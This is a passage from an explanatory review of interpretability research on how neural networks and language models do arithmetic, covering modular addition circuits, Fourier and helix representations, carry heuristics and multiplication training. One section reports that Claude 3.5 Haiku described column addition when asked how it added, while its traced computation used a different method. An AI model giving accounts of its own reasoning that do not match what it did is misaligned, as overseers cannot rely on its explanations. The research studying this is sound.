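The first factor is the distance from the midpoint to the centre, which is zero when the two numbers are opposite each other. On the 12-hour clock, 1 + 7 and 2 + 8 have different sums, but both midpoints are at the centre. In one network, a single circle gave the right answer for only 32.8% of sums, and three circles did so for 91.4%. The full network made no errors, because numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle are closer together on another.

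The formula explained about 99% of the variation in the logits from each of three isolated circles, compared with 75% for the Clock formula. But many networks fitted neither description. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers and 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers passed a strict test for circular representations. Zhong and colleagues left the other solutions largely unexplained.

### One template for several mechanisms

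*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that the Clock and the Pizza are versions of one abstract algorithm. It relates this algorithm to the Chinese remainder theorem, which allows a problem with a large modulus to be split into problems with smaller ones. For a modulus of 12, the smaller ones can be 3 and 4. The sum 9 + 5 = 14 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, so the answer must be 2, 5, 8 or 11. It also leaves 2 when divided by 4, so the answer must be 2, 6 or 10. The answer is therefore 2, the only number on both lists.

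The three rules for 226 − 68 also narrowed down the candidates, but here one recipe generates all the lists. The exact theorem does not help with prime moduli such as 59 or 113, which have no smaller factors. McCracken and colleagues found that neurons instead respond to *approximate cosets*, groups of numbers that lie close together on a particular circle. Each frequency arranges the numbers differently, so several overlapping groups can identify the answer.

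They also worked out how many frequencies this takes. Suppose $m$ random frequencies each cast a cosine vote of equal strength, and $n$ is the modulus. The right answer beats every other answer by more than $\delta m$, with probability at least $\rho$, if

$$m > \frac{2\ln n - 2\ln(2-2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta)-1}.$$

For $n = 113$, $\rho = 0.9$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the right-hand side is about 5.2, so six frequencies are enough. A modulus ten times as large needs two more frequencies, whereas a bag of heuristics with one rule for each block of ten needs ten times as many range rules. In the experiments, the number of frequencies also grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus. How many neurons each frequency needs is an open question.

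In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) then compared hundreds of networks with one hidden layer. The supposed Clock networks had almost the same first-layer representation as the Pizza networks, a disc formed by adding two points on a circle. So did a Clock network that Zhong and colleagues had released. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the textbook Clock is possible but does not arise naturally. Their result challenges the earlier account of how networks combine the two angles, but not the finding that the logits peak at the correct remainder. The case for a single algorithm is less certain, because the two studies share several researchers and a template that leaves the details open is easier to match than a specific procedure.

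He and colleagues explain how exact answers can come from neurons that are individually unreliable. In an idealised two-layer network with a prime modulus $p$, the combined logit for $c$ is proportional to

$$-1 + \frac{p}{2}[c=a+b] + \frac{p}{4}\left([c=2a]+[c=2b]\right),$$

where each bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true modulo $p$, and 0 otherwise. For 9 + 5 modulo 23, the correct answer, 14, scores 10.5. The wrong answers 18 and 10 score 4.75, and all others score −1. Each neuron also votes for other wrong answers, but these errors cancel because the neurons' preferred positions are spread evenly around the circle. The proof assumes perfect balance, which trained networks only approximate. Still, it shows that a majority vote among noisy parts can implement an exact procedure.

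### What makes these networks special

The same idea extends to some other tasks, including multiplication modulo a prime. Earlier studies found a confusing mixture of frequencies in networks that do this. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that the pattern becomes simple once the numbers are arranged as powers of a suitable base. The network multiplies numbers by adding their exponents on a clock. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is $3^2$ and 6 is $3^3$, so their product is $3^5$, or 5. A mechanism can therefore look disorganised because researchers describe it in the wrong terms.

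But these networks learn under unusual conditions. Nanda and colleagues trained theirs on a single task with 12,769 possible inputs, repeating the same 3,830 or so examples 40,000 times under strong weight decay. Modular addition also suits circles particularly well, because its numbers wrap around and it requires no carrying between digits. A language model has to learn many other skills with the same weights, and Varma and colleagues expect its circuits to vary widely in how efficient they are and how quickly they are learned.

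The learned procedure also works for only one modulus. The Clock formula applies to any modulus, but a network trained on 113 symbols has no representation for a 114th. The network is exact across its whole task only because that task is finite. Even so, researchers have reported Clock-like addition in language models, which learn arithmetic under very different conditions.

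## Are the heuristics in language models parts of one addition procedure?

The neurons that Nikankin and colleagues labelled as heuristics favour answers in a certain range, or answers with a certain last digit or remainder. The Clock algorithm also scores answers by their remainders. Several groups have therefore proposed that such neurons are parts of one procedure, in which a language model places numbers on circles and adds their positions. Both sides have studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, so differences between models cannot fully explain the disagreement.

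A *Fourier feature* represents a number by its position on one such circle. On a circle with a period of 10, the numbers 7, 17 and 27 share a position. Ordinary sums do not wrap around, so a model that adds this way also has to keep track of how large the answer is.

### Rough size and exact remainder

In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-2-XL, which has 48 layers, on sums of two numbers up to 260. The model then got 99.7% of unseen sums right. The researchers converted the residual stream after each layer into logits for the number tokens. Between layers 20 and 30, the number with the highest logit was usually wrong but often within 10 of the right answer, and later layers corrected it. For example, when the model added 15 and 93, the MLP in layer 33 favoured all even numbers, and the one in layer 45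 favoured numbers ending in 8, like the answer, 108.

Fourier analysis can rewrite any pattern of logits as a sum of waves. Here a few waves were much stronger than the rest. Long waves gave a broad peak near the answer, and short waves with periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10 peaked at numbers with the right remainder. For 15 + 93, the five strongest waves alone gave 108 the highest logit.

Zhou and colleagues tested whether the model needs these waves by filtering them out of its layers' outputs. They counted periods of up to about 10 as short. The table shows the model's accuracy after filtering.

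| Waves removed | From attention | From MLP layers | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 99.1% | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| Short | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

The errors also fitted the explanation. Without long waves in the MLP layers, the model was off by 10, 50 or 100 but still got the last digit right. Without short waves in attention, it was off by less than 6. Estimating the size of the answer and finding its remainder are therefore separate jobs in this model. Not all models seem to split these jobs between MLP layers and attention. In Llama 3 8B, the addition circuit has no attention heads after layer 16, so MLP layers must do most of both jobs.

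The short waves came from the model's earlier training on text. When Zhou and colleagues trained the same network on addition from random weights, it reached 94.4% accuracy and showed no strong short waves, and its wrong answers were often off by one. A smaller version, GPT-2-small, reached only 54% when trained this way, but it reached 100% in all five runs when it used fixed number vectors from a model trained on text.

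However, waves in the number vectors are weak evidence of how a model adds. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that these waves are universal in language models, but that only certain combinations of data, architecture, tokenizer and training method produce a representation in which a linear classifier can separate numbers by their remainders.

### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three language models that had no extra training on arithmetic. They gave each model all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B got 77.2% and Llama 3.1 8B got 98.0%.

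The researchers proposed that each model represents a number $a$ by its size together with its position on four circles:

$$h_a \approx C\,B(a)^{\top},$$
$$B(a)=\left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \dots,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4}\right].$$

Here $h_a$ is the residual stream at the token for $a$, the periods $T_1$ to $T_4$ are 2, 5, 10 and 100, and $C$ is a matrix that Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted to the model's activations. With a single circle, the formula traces a helix, because as $a$ increases, the point goes round the circle while the linear term moves it steadily forward. They call the version with several circles a generalized helix.

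The formula reduces 4,096 numbers in GPT-J's residual stream to nine. To test whether these nine contain the information the model uses, the researchers ran GPT-J on a sum with a different first operand and patched in the helix version of the original operand. This raised the logit of the original answer by up to 7.21, compared with 8.34 when they patched in the full activity. The corresponding increases were 6.83 for the circles without the linear term, 6.13 for nine directions chosen by principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which activity varies most, and 3.09 for a polynomial with nine terms. A helix fitted to the numbers in scrambled order had no useful effect, so the formula isn't flexible enough to fit anything.

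The next step is to turn the helices for $a$ and $b$ into the helix for $a+b$. In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the two operands to the last position. MLPs in layers 14 to 18 then build the helix for the sum, and MLPs in layers 19 to 27 convert it into logits. At some layers, the helix for $a+b$, which uses nine numbers, captured the relevant activity at the last position better than 27 principal components did.

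Kantamneni and Tegmark also found that about 1% of GPT-J's neurons were enough to get 80% of the tested sums right. They described the input to each of these neurons as a combination of linear terms and waves in $a$, $b$ and $a+b$. Replacing the real inputs with these descriptions kept roughly 75% of the performance.

Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that language models use the Clock algorithm, but they did not find the operation that combines the two helices. They suspect that it uses the same trigonometric identities as in the small networks. The helix for the sum had a weaker effect in Llama 3.1 8B than in the other two models, and they think Llama probably uses a modified algorithm. This difference in Llama weakens their case against the bag of heuristics, because Nikankin and colleagues obtained their most detailed results from the closely related Llama 3 8B.

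Their work does suggest why a model would use several circles instead of just adding sizes. They fitted a straight line to GPT-J's number representations and added numbers by adding positions along it. Although the fit was nearly perfect, this gave the right answer for fewer than 20% of sums below 100, whereas GPT-J got more than 80% right. Small errors in position are enough to confuse 57 with 58 on a line, but these numbers are on opposite sides of a circle with period 2.

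### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) found a similar split between size and last digit without assuming that numbers lie on circles. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, they studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. They trained a substitute for its MLP layers with 30 million units, called features, that are easier to interpret than neurons. They traced which features influenced the answer to a prompt and checked these influences by changing the features in the original model.

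For 36 + 59, one path estimated the size of the answer by combining a number near 36 with a number near 60, and favoured answers near 92. The other path contained a feature that responds when one operand ends in 6 and the other in 9, and favours answers that end in 5. Together they gave 95. The estimate did not have to be exact, because 95 is the closest number to 92 that ends in 5. A model can therefore get the tens digit right without a separate step that carries the 1 from 6 + 9 = 15.

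When asked how it had found the answer, Claude described column addition, including the carried 1. The researchers traced the model's activity for this longer prompt and found the same two paths as before. They say the description doesn't match the method because the model learned to explain addition from explanations in its training text, while training shaped its method of adding only through the answers. A model's description of its method is therefore poor evidence of whether it uses an algorithm.

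The feature for 6 and 9 is narrow, as a heuristic should be, but it is also active outside plain sums. It was active in a table of astronomical measurements, where a period of about 39 minutes began at minute 6 and the next number was 45. It was also active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. That volume appeared in 1995, 36 years after 1959, the year before the journal's first volume. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this feature with the one for 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998.

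A set of such features, one for each pair of last digits, would be the addition table that children learn for column addition, so a narrow feature can be part of a general procedure. The study does not show how complete Claude's table is, because it examines only a few examples in detail. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the examples they present are the successes.

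### Six months after August

If a model has one procedure for addition, it should use the same components in different tasks. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues tested this in Llama 3.1 8B in *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026). They gave the model questions such as "What month is six months after August?", similar questions about weekdays and hours, and plain sums of numbers from 1 to 100.

Feucht and colleagues found that, to work out which month is six months after August, the model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and then converts 14 to February. Earlier research had found that language models arrange months in a circle, so the model could instead have moved half a turn from August, which would be a Clock with modulus 12.

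They first used distributed alignment search to find where the model combines its inputs. Just before the MLP in layer 18, they could swap the starting month or the number of months separately, with success rates of 93% and 98%. After this MLP, they could no longer do so reliably, but they could swap the answer 85% of the time. Transfers between tasks are more convincing, because a flexible search can find variables that a model does not use. When the researchers copied the activity they had found for "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, they expected the model to answer February. Such transfers produced the expected month about as often as the model normally answers month questions correctly. Transfers to questions about weekdays and hours worked at least 40% of the time.

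Copying in the other direction, from a month question into an addition problem, produced the expected number in more than 60% of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high, and never produced a month. Questions with the sums 9 and 21 gave different numbers, although both lead to September, so the model had not yet reduced the sum to a number from 1 to 12. When the model answered a month question wrongly, such as 20 months after October, copying still produced the correct sum in 63% of cases. In those cases, the model had added correctly but then failed to convert the sum into a month.

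The researchers traced much of the addition to 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of the neurons in that layer's MLP. They tested these neurons by switching them off, and then by switching off all the others in that MLP.

| Task | Normal accuracy | Without the 28 | With only the 28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sums of numbers from 1 to 100 | 95% | 24% | 86% |
| Months, up to 12 ahead | 81% | 37% | 78% |
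| Weekdays, up to 7 ahead | 92% | 41% | 90% |
| Hours, up to 24 ahead | 93% | 51% | 81% |

The two tests together show that these 28 neurons account for most of what this MLP contributes to all four tasks. Separate rules for months, hours and plain sums would not depend on the same few neurons. The last column does not show that the 28 neurons can add by themselves, because all the other layers and the attention heads were still working.

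The neurons form groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Each group's response to the sum repeats with its own period, and the group writes to a circle with the same period. For "four hours after 18:00", the model has to add 18 and 4. On the circle with period 10, each step is 36 degrees, so 18 is at 648 degrees, which is the same as 288, and 4 is at 144. These angles add up to 432 degrees, a full turn plus 72, which is the position of 2. The circle with period 20 also gives 2, so the sum could be 2, 22, 42 and so on. The circles with larger periods give the approximate size of the sum, which narrows the answer to 22.

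Each neuron pushes along a fixed direction, forwards or backwards depending on its activity. Together, a group's pushes add up to a vector that points roughly at the right position, such as 72 degrees, which no single neuron produces alone. Two neurons with period 2 help separate odd from even answers. When Feucht and colleagues switched off just these two, probability moved from the correct answer to its neighbours.

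Llama's design may help explain the step that Kantamneni and Tegmark could not. The identities multiply features of the two operands, and each neuron in Llama multiplies two readings of the residual stream to compute its activity. For the tasks with months, weekdays and hours, about 17 of the 28 neurons take one reading mainly from the starting point and the other mainly from the number of steps. In plain sums, however, both readings mix the two operands, so the multiplication follows the identities less closely.

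Other results are less clear. The researchers could steer the model towards a different sum by changing its position on the circles. This worked on average in all four tasks, but they had to make the circles ten times larger than normal, and it mostly failed for some questions. The interpretability company Goodfire, where several of the researchers work, calls the explanation "compelling, but incomplete" in *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*. It is also unclear how the model numbers weekdays. Transfers into plain sums gave results as if Monday were 5, while steering worked best with Saturday as 0. Feucht and colleagues do not claim to understand this, and they studied only one model.

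### One neuron, two descriptions

A neuron can be both a heuristic and part of a Fourier sum. Take the rule "the result ends in 8", and let the bracket below equal 1 when $n$ ends in 8 and 0 otherwise. Then, for every whole number $n$,

$$[n \text{ ends in } 8] = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{k=0}^{9}\cos\frac{2\pi k(n-8)}{10}.$$

All ten cosines equal 1 if $n$ ends in 8 and add up to 0 otherwise, so a last-digit rule is a sum of Fourier waves. Apart from a constant, these waves have periods of 10, 5, 3⅓, 2.5 and 2, and all except 3⅓ are among the strong waves that Zhou and colleagues found.

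The labels that Nikankin and colleagues used do not distinguish between the two descriptions either. Their test uses the prompts on which a neuron is most active. Suppose a neuron's score on that test follows a wave with period 10 that peaks when the sum ends in 8. About a tenth of all sums end in 8, and the score is highest on those. The neuron would be labeled a last-digit heuristic, even though it also responds to sums that end in 7 or 9 and is one part of a circular representation.

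The Fourier description needs the same caution, because any pattern of activity can be written as a sum of waves. The waves are evidence of a procedure only if a few periods recur, neurons with the same period work together, and those neurons produce a value that the rest of the model uses. The 28 neurons in Llama meet all three conditions. In the questions about months, the sum 14 is an intermediate variable that an algorithm would have but a bag of heuristics doesn't need.

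The two accounts may also describe different stages, with the model computing the sum once and then using many overlapping rules to turn it into a token. In GPT-J, the later MLP layers mostly convert a finished sum into logits, and many of the heuristic neurons in Llama's middle and late layers could do the same. A neuron in layer 24 that favours results between 150 and 180 need not compute the subtraction if an earlier layer has already done so. This would also fit Naganna and colleagues' finding that problems written as symbols, words or code share many late neurons.

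For adding small numbers, the evidence therefore favours one shared procedure over a collection of unrelated rules. It is approximate because it combines a rough size with several remainders, and it differs from both column addition and a textbook Clock.

### Where the accounts still disagree

The case for a shared procedure is much weaker for the other operators. Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the helix on a few other tasks in which only one number varied. For subtracting 23, the helix did almost as well as the full activity, raising the logit by 7.05 compared with 7.45. For multiplying by 1.5, it raised the logit by only 5.16, compared with 7.86 for the full activity and 6.65 for nine directions from principal component analysis. The principal component directions also did better than the helix for dividing by 5. These tests show how the model represents one operand but not how it combines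 two. Feucht and colleagues studied only forward steps and plain addition. Multiplication and division could therefore still depend on a bag of heuristics, perhaps one that uses the same number representations.

Some neurons also fit the periods of the decimal system poorly. Nikankin and colleagues found a multiplication neuron for multiples of 13 and a division neuron for 1, 2, 7 and 8, and no short rule about circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100 predicts either one. Even in Llama, where two neurons have period 2, one responds when an odd and an even number make an odd sum, but the other responds only when both numbers are even, although two odd numbers also make an even sum. In GPT-J, describing the important neurons as waves left about a quarter of their performance unexplained. This remainder could come from imprecise fits or from real heuristics that work alongside the procedure.

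The models' errors don't show whether the heuristics form one addition procedure, because a bag of separate heuristics with reliable last-digit rules and weak range rules would also produce errors that are multiples of 10. When GPT-J gave a wrong number, it was 10 too low in 46% of cases and 10 too high in 28%. Kantamneni and Tegmark tested whether failures to carry caused these errors, but answers that were 10 too low were not significantly more common when the last digits called for a carry. They attribute the errors to the final conversion, because strong waves with period 10 also raise the logits of the numbers 10 above and below the answer. Zhou and colleagues found that all the errors of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on their sums were multiples of 10.

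More detailed error patterns could separate the accounts. A noisy procedure should get worse smoothly as its waves become less precise, while a bag of heuristics should fail wherever particular rules are missing or weak. *Close enough?* (2026) cites work by Štefánik and colleagues that could predict a model's arithmetic accuracy from how closely its output representation follows sine waves. This favours the procedure. All three models that Kantamneni and Tegmark tested had more trouble with larger operands. In Llama, keeping only the 28 neurons caused errors mostly when both operands were large, which Feucht and colleagues attribute to missing neurons with long periods. A bag could also produce that pattern if training text contains fewer sums of large numbers, so the model learns weaker rules for them.

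## How do models handle carries in longer sums?

When an answer fits into one token, a model may not need a separate carrying step, as with 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Longer numbers take several tokens, and some models use one token per digit. These models write the answer from left to right, so they must produce the leftmost digit first, even though it can depend on every column to its right. For example, 444 + 555 is 999, but 445 + 555 is 1000.

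A rule that checks only a few columns gets most sums right and fails on a predictable minority, while a full procedure has to follow a carry however far it travels. Sums with long carries can therefore help distinguish a model that uses such a rule from one that uses the full procedure.

### Looking one column ahead

Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, proposed that language models guess each carry from the next column alone. If the two digits in that column sum to $t$, the guess is

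$$\text{carry} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } t \le 8,\\ 0 \text{ or } 1 \text{ at random} & \text{if } t = 9,\\ 1 & \text{if } t \ge 10. \end{cases}$$

A model that uses only the tens digits to decide whether to carry into the hundreds can get the hundreds digit of 147 + 293 right, because the tens sum to 13 and the hundreds digit is 1 + 2 + 1 = 4. But it would give the same hundreds digit for 147 + 251 = 398 and 147 + 255 = 402, because the tens sum to 9 in both. In the second sum, the units add to 12 and carry 1 into the tens, which then total 10 and carry 1 into the hundreds.

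Unlike a collection of unrelated rules, this heuristic is the same at every column. It resembles column addition that stops after one step.

With more numbers to add, carries can be larger and the next column determines the carry less often. In 186 + 261 + 198 + 256, the tens sum to 28, so the carry into the hundreds could be 2 or 3, depending on the units. Baeumel and colleagues calculated how often the heuristic gets the first digit right by treating every possible column sum as equally likely. This overestimates its accuracy for two numbers, because 9 is the most common sum of two digits and the only one that leaves the carry undetermined. If all digits are equally common, the next column fails to determine the carry in $(k-1)/10$ of cases for $k$ numbers, up to ten, and the heuristic is right with probability $1-(k-1)/20$. The table compares both predictions with results from the first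 version of the paper for Mistral 7B, which uses one token per digit. All the numbers had three digits.

| Numbers added | Prediction in the paper | With equally common digits | First digit right | Whole answer right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 97.4% | 95% | 94.6% | 93.4% |
| 3 | 92.8% | 90% | 87.8% | 64.9% |
| 4 | 87.8% | 85% | 79.2% | 41.7% |
| 6 | 77.3% | 75% | 64.3% | 5.5% |
| 8 | 66.4% | 65% | 43.6% | 0.2% |
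| 10 | 55.5% | 55% | 16.1% | 0.0% |

The heuristic fits well for sums of two or three numbers, but Mistral does much worse than predicted on sums of eight or ten. Baeumel and colleagues suspect this is because training text contains few sums that long.

### How far the models really look

Accuracy could decline for many reasons, so two-number sums with different kinds of carry are a better test. Baeumel and colleagues made 100 sums of each kind and measured how often three models wrote the correct hundreds digit.

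| Tens digits sum to | Carry from units | Example | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 or less | No | 231 + 124 | 100% | 98% | 100% |
| 8 or less | Yes | 236 + 125 | 100% | 96% | 99% |
| 10 or more | No | 252 + 163 | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| 9 | No | 256 + 142 | 71% | 75% | 80% |
| 9 | Yes | 246 + 155 | 77% | 68% | 94% |

The errors are concentrated where the heuristic predicts them. But the models must make some use of the units, although not reliably. A model that ignored the units would carry equally often in the last two rows, even if it favoured one answer, so its two accuracies would add up to about 100%. Mistral's add up to 148% and the larger Gemma model's to 174%.

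Probing results suggest the same weakness. When Mistral and Gemma 2 9B were about to write the hundreds digit, probes decoded the answer's units digit with less than 24% accuracy at every layer, but decoded the tens digit much better. However, a model only needs to represent whether the units produce a carry, and these probes did not test for that directly.

Baeumel and colleagues also tested what causes the carry in Gemma 2 9B. Earlier work had identified separate groups of neurons for the hundreds and tens digits, but none for the units. The researchers copied the tens neurons' activity from 347 + 482, where the tens produce a carry, into 347 + 231, where they don't. Across 200 such pairs, the probability of the original hundreds digit fell by 49.6 percentage points, and the probability of the digit one higher rose by 48.8. The tens neurons therefore pass on a carry, as the tens column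 does in column addition.

The digits a model writes after a mistake fit column addition less well. If a model starts its answer to 246 + 155 with a 3 instead of a 4, adding each column separately would give 301. Baeumel and colleagues found that models tend to write 391, which is much closer to the right answer, 401. An estimate of the sum's size seems to influence the later digits.

### Digits inside larger tokens

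Llama 3 8B, which uses three-digit tokens, correctly answered almost all the sums in the five categories above, including those where a carry passes through a 9. In six-digit sums, it has to write the first three digits before the last three. In 111,382 + 111,634 = 223,016, the tens produce a carry that passes through the hundreds to the thousands. The model's accuracy on the thousands digit dropped sharply on sums like this.

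Llama 3 70B had the same difficulty. It got the thousands digit right in 48% of these sums, compared with 67% when the hundreds digits produced the carry themselves and 79% when there was no carry. It also made many other mistakes, so its results are harder to interpret. Still, Llama 3 8B can handle a carry through a 9 within a token but often fails when the carry crosses into another token.

To look one digit into the next token, a model needs access to the separate digits of a number such as 382. Levy and Geva (2025), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, found that Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B have this access. They trained probes to read each digit as a position on a circle with ten steps. On numbers not used in training, the probes got every digit right in 91% and 92% of cases, averaged over most layers. Probes for digits in base 9 or 11 almost always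 failed, and so did a probe that read the whole number from one circle.

These digit circles may be the ones Kantamneni and Tegmark described. On a circle with period 100, the numbers 40 to 49 occupy one tenth of the circumference, so a probe can read the tens digit from a number's position on that circle.

Errors also tend to affect single digits. When Llama 3 8B added seven numbers, most of its wrong answers were off by a multiple of 10 or 100. When it added four to eight numbers, about 80% of its wrong answers differed from the correct sum in only one digit, often not the last one.

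Levy and Geva then tested whether the model uses the circles. They gave it prompts such as "375 + 0 =" and moved one digit half a turn around its circle. Moving the tens digit, for example, should change 375 to 325. The model gave exactly the intended number only 10% to 15% of the time, although about half of its answers came close. Replacing the number at random would succeed 0.1% of the time. The digit circles therefore affect the answer, but the model probably also has other information about the number.

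### Borderline carries in larger models

Carries also caused many errors in leading models of 2025. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked several models to add two numbers of 1 to 100 digits and give only the answer. Accuracy fell as the numbers grew longer, except when Gemini 2.5 Pro could run code, which made it far more reliable.

Many mistakes were *close carry errors*, in which the model carries when a column's total, including any carry into it, is 9, or fails to carry when the total is 10. Most of the other errors that the researchers could explain came from adding digits in the wrong columns. Together, the two types accounted for 87.9% of errors by Claude Opus 4.1, 62.9% by GPT-5 and 92.4% by Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5 did better when the number of digits was a multiple of three, probably because its tokenizer groups digits in threes from the left.

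One-column lookahead explains only some close carry errors. When a column's own digits sum to 10, the heuristic always predicts the carry correctly, but a model may still miss it. A noisy estimate of the remaining digits could cause both this error and the ones that lookahead explains, because both occur near the point where a carry begins.

Bie and colleagues found that each close carry seems to fail independently with some probability $p$, so a sum with $n$ of them is correct with probability $(1-p)^n$. A random 100-digit sum has about 19 close carries. If each fails 1% of the time, about 83% of such sums will have no close-carry errors. This pattern suggests that the model repeats one unreliable step along the number, although a collection of equally unreliable rules could also produce it.

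### Carry circuits in small transformers

In *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, Quirke and Barez (2023) trained a one-layer transformer only on five-digit sums, with a separate token for each digit. The model uses three attention heads to produce a middle digit of the answer. The first handles the sum of that column's digits. The second detects whether the column to the right produces a carry, sums to 9 or does neither, and the third detects whether the column after that produces a carry. Quirke and Barez believe that the MLP layer then looks up the answer digit among the 10 × 3 × 2 = 60 combinations, but they did not confirm this experimentally.

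This model looks only two columns ahead, so it can solve 45 + 55 = 100 but not 445 + 555 = 1000, where the carry has to pass through two columns that sum to 9. About 1.35% of random five-digit sums contain such a carry. In *Arithmetic in Transformers Explained* (Quirke, Neo and Barez, 2025), a one-layer model of this kind got 1.26% of sums wrong, so these long carries could account for nearly all its errors.

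Quirke, Neo and Barez solved the problem by adding a second layer. Their two-layer models sort each column into one of three types: a definite carry if the digits sum to 10 or more, a possible carry if they sum to 9, and no carry otherwise. The models then combine these types from right to left. A possible carry becomes definite if the column to its right produces a carry. In 147 + 255, the units have a definite carry and the tens a possible one, so the tens also produce a carry and the hundreds digit is 4. The model computes this before it writes the first digit of the answer.

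With three attention heads per layer, these models got more than 99.999% of sums right for most lengths up to 13 digits. The 14-digit model made 199 errors per million sums, and the 15-digit model made 10. The training data included extra examples of rare carries. Such examples alone did not reduce the one-layer model's final loss, so the second layer seems to be essential.

All fifteen two-layer models, for sums of 5 to 15 digits, contained the same carry steps. One short description therefore covers all of them, as one would expect of an algorithm. But the researchers trained each model for a single length, so the results don't show that any one model can add numbers of arbitrary length.

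Kruthoff (2024), in *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers*, found a similar division of labour in two-layer models that produce all the digits of an answer at once. These models solved every three-digit sum. The first layer adds the digits in each column and separates totals of 10 or more from smaller ones. Attention in the second layer determines where a carry is needed, and the final MLP layer adds it.

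When Kruthoff switched off this last MLP layer, the models still got at least 90% of the digits right in sums without carries. Where a digit needed a carried 1, their answer was almost always one too low. In one model, switching off about 86 neurons removed carrying completely and left sums without carries intact. This is strong evidence of an intermediate step, because the models use the same neurons in many different sums, and switching them off causes exactly the error expected from a missing carry.

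The procedure did not extend to longer numbers by itself. Models trained on three-digit sums solved only 10% to 15% of six-digit ones, but adding 100 six-digit examples to the training data brought accuracy close to 100%.

Evidence for such circuits in larger models is less complete. Kruthoff found that Llemma 7B, a language model trained for mathematics, also separates columns that need a carry from those that don't. It solved 87% of four-digit sums, and 64% of its errors involved carries. *How do autoregressive transformers solve full addition?* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) traced carries to a few attention heads in the middle layers, each of which handles carries of a different length. This is closer to a bag of heuristics than to one carry rule, because a longer carry needs another head.

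### Why multiplication is harder to learn

Multiplication requires a model to combine many more digits before it can carry. Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, trained small transformers to multiply two four-digit numbers. They wrote all the numbers with the units digit first, so the models could carry in the usual direction. If $a_i$ and $b_j$ are the digits of the two numbers, counted from the units as position 0, each digit $c_k$ of the answer comes from a running sum:

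$$\hat c_k = \sum_{i+j=k} a_i b_j + \left\lfloor \frac{\hat c_{k-1}}{10} \right\rfloor, \qquad c_k = \hat c_k \bmod 10,$$

with no carry at the start. For 12 × 34, the first running sum is 2 × 4 = 8. The second is 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10, which gives 0 and a carry of 1. The third is 1 × 3 + 1 = 4, so the answer is 408. With four-digit numbers, $c_3$ already depends on ten products of digits, and $c_6$ depends on all sixteen.

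With standard training, a two-layer model got less than 1% of products right, although about 81% of its digits were correct. It first learned the two lowest digits and the highest one, then the third-lowest, but never the four in between. A 12-layer model did no better, but Bai and colleagues cite another study in which a model with two billion parameters reached 95%.

Either of two changes to training solved the problem for the small model. In the first, the researchers trained it on examples with written intermediate steps, then removed a few tokens of these steps in each round until only the question and answer remained. The resulting model got every product in the test right without writing any steps. In the second, they used no written steps but also trained the model to predict the running sum $\hat c_k$ from its internal activity at each digit, which raised accuracy to 99%.

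In the model that learned from disappearing steps, the first layer collects pairs of digits and stores information about their products at earlier positions. The second layer retrieves the products needed for the next digit. Probes could read the running sum much more accurately from this model than from the one with standard training. Since both models have the same architecture, the standard model's failure comes from its training rather than from a limit on what two layers can compute.

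*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) argues that multiplication does not itself require links between distant digits, and that the distance comes from writing the digits in a single line. If the products of digits are laid out in a two-dimensional grid, each step involves only neighbouring cells, and a model with 321 parameters is enough. This is consistent with the experiments by Bai and colleagues, whose transformers received the digits in a line. It implies that standard training fails partly because of the input format, and that a task which looks difficult for a transformer may have a very short procedure.

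## How can researchers tell heuristics from an algorithm?

Researchers use several kinds of evidence to tell heuristics from algorithms. The table lists them roughly from weakest to strongest, using the carry from the units column as an example.

| Evidence | Result for a carry | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Readable | A probe can tell from the model's activity whether the units produce a carry | Whether the model uses this information |
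| Necessary | Without a component, the model gets sums with a carry wrong | What the component contributes, and whether spare copies exist elsewhere |
| Sufficient | The model still adds correctly when only a few components are intact | How those components produce the answer |
| Predicted change | Swapping the carry changes the answer by exactly 10 | Whether the model normally produces its answers this way |
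| Unfamiliar inputs | The same swap works with new numbers and formats | What happens outside the tested range |

A mechanism can pass a stronger test and fail a weaker one, so researchers need several kinds of evidence together.

### When a model doesn't use a readable value

Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, trained transformers to find one digit of a number written in another base. Given a number $N$, a base $B$ and a digit position $D$, counted from 0 on the right, the answer is

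$$y = \left\lfloor \frac{N}{B^D} \right\rfloor \bmod B.$$

For example, 226 in base 5 is 1401, so the digit in position 2 is 4. In the formula, 5² = 25 goes into 226 nine times, and dividing 9 by 5 leaves a remainder of 4.

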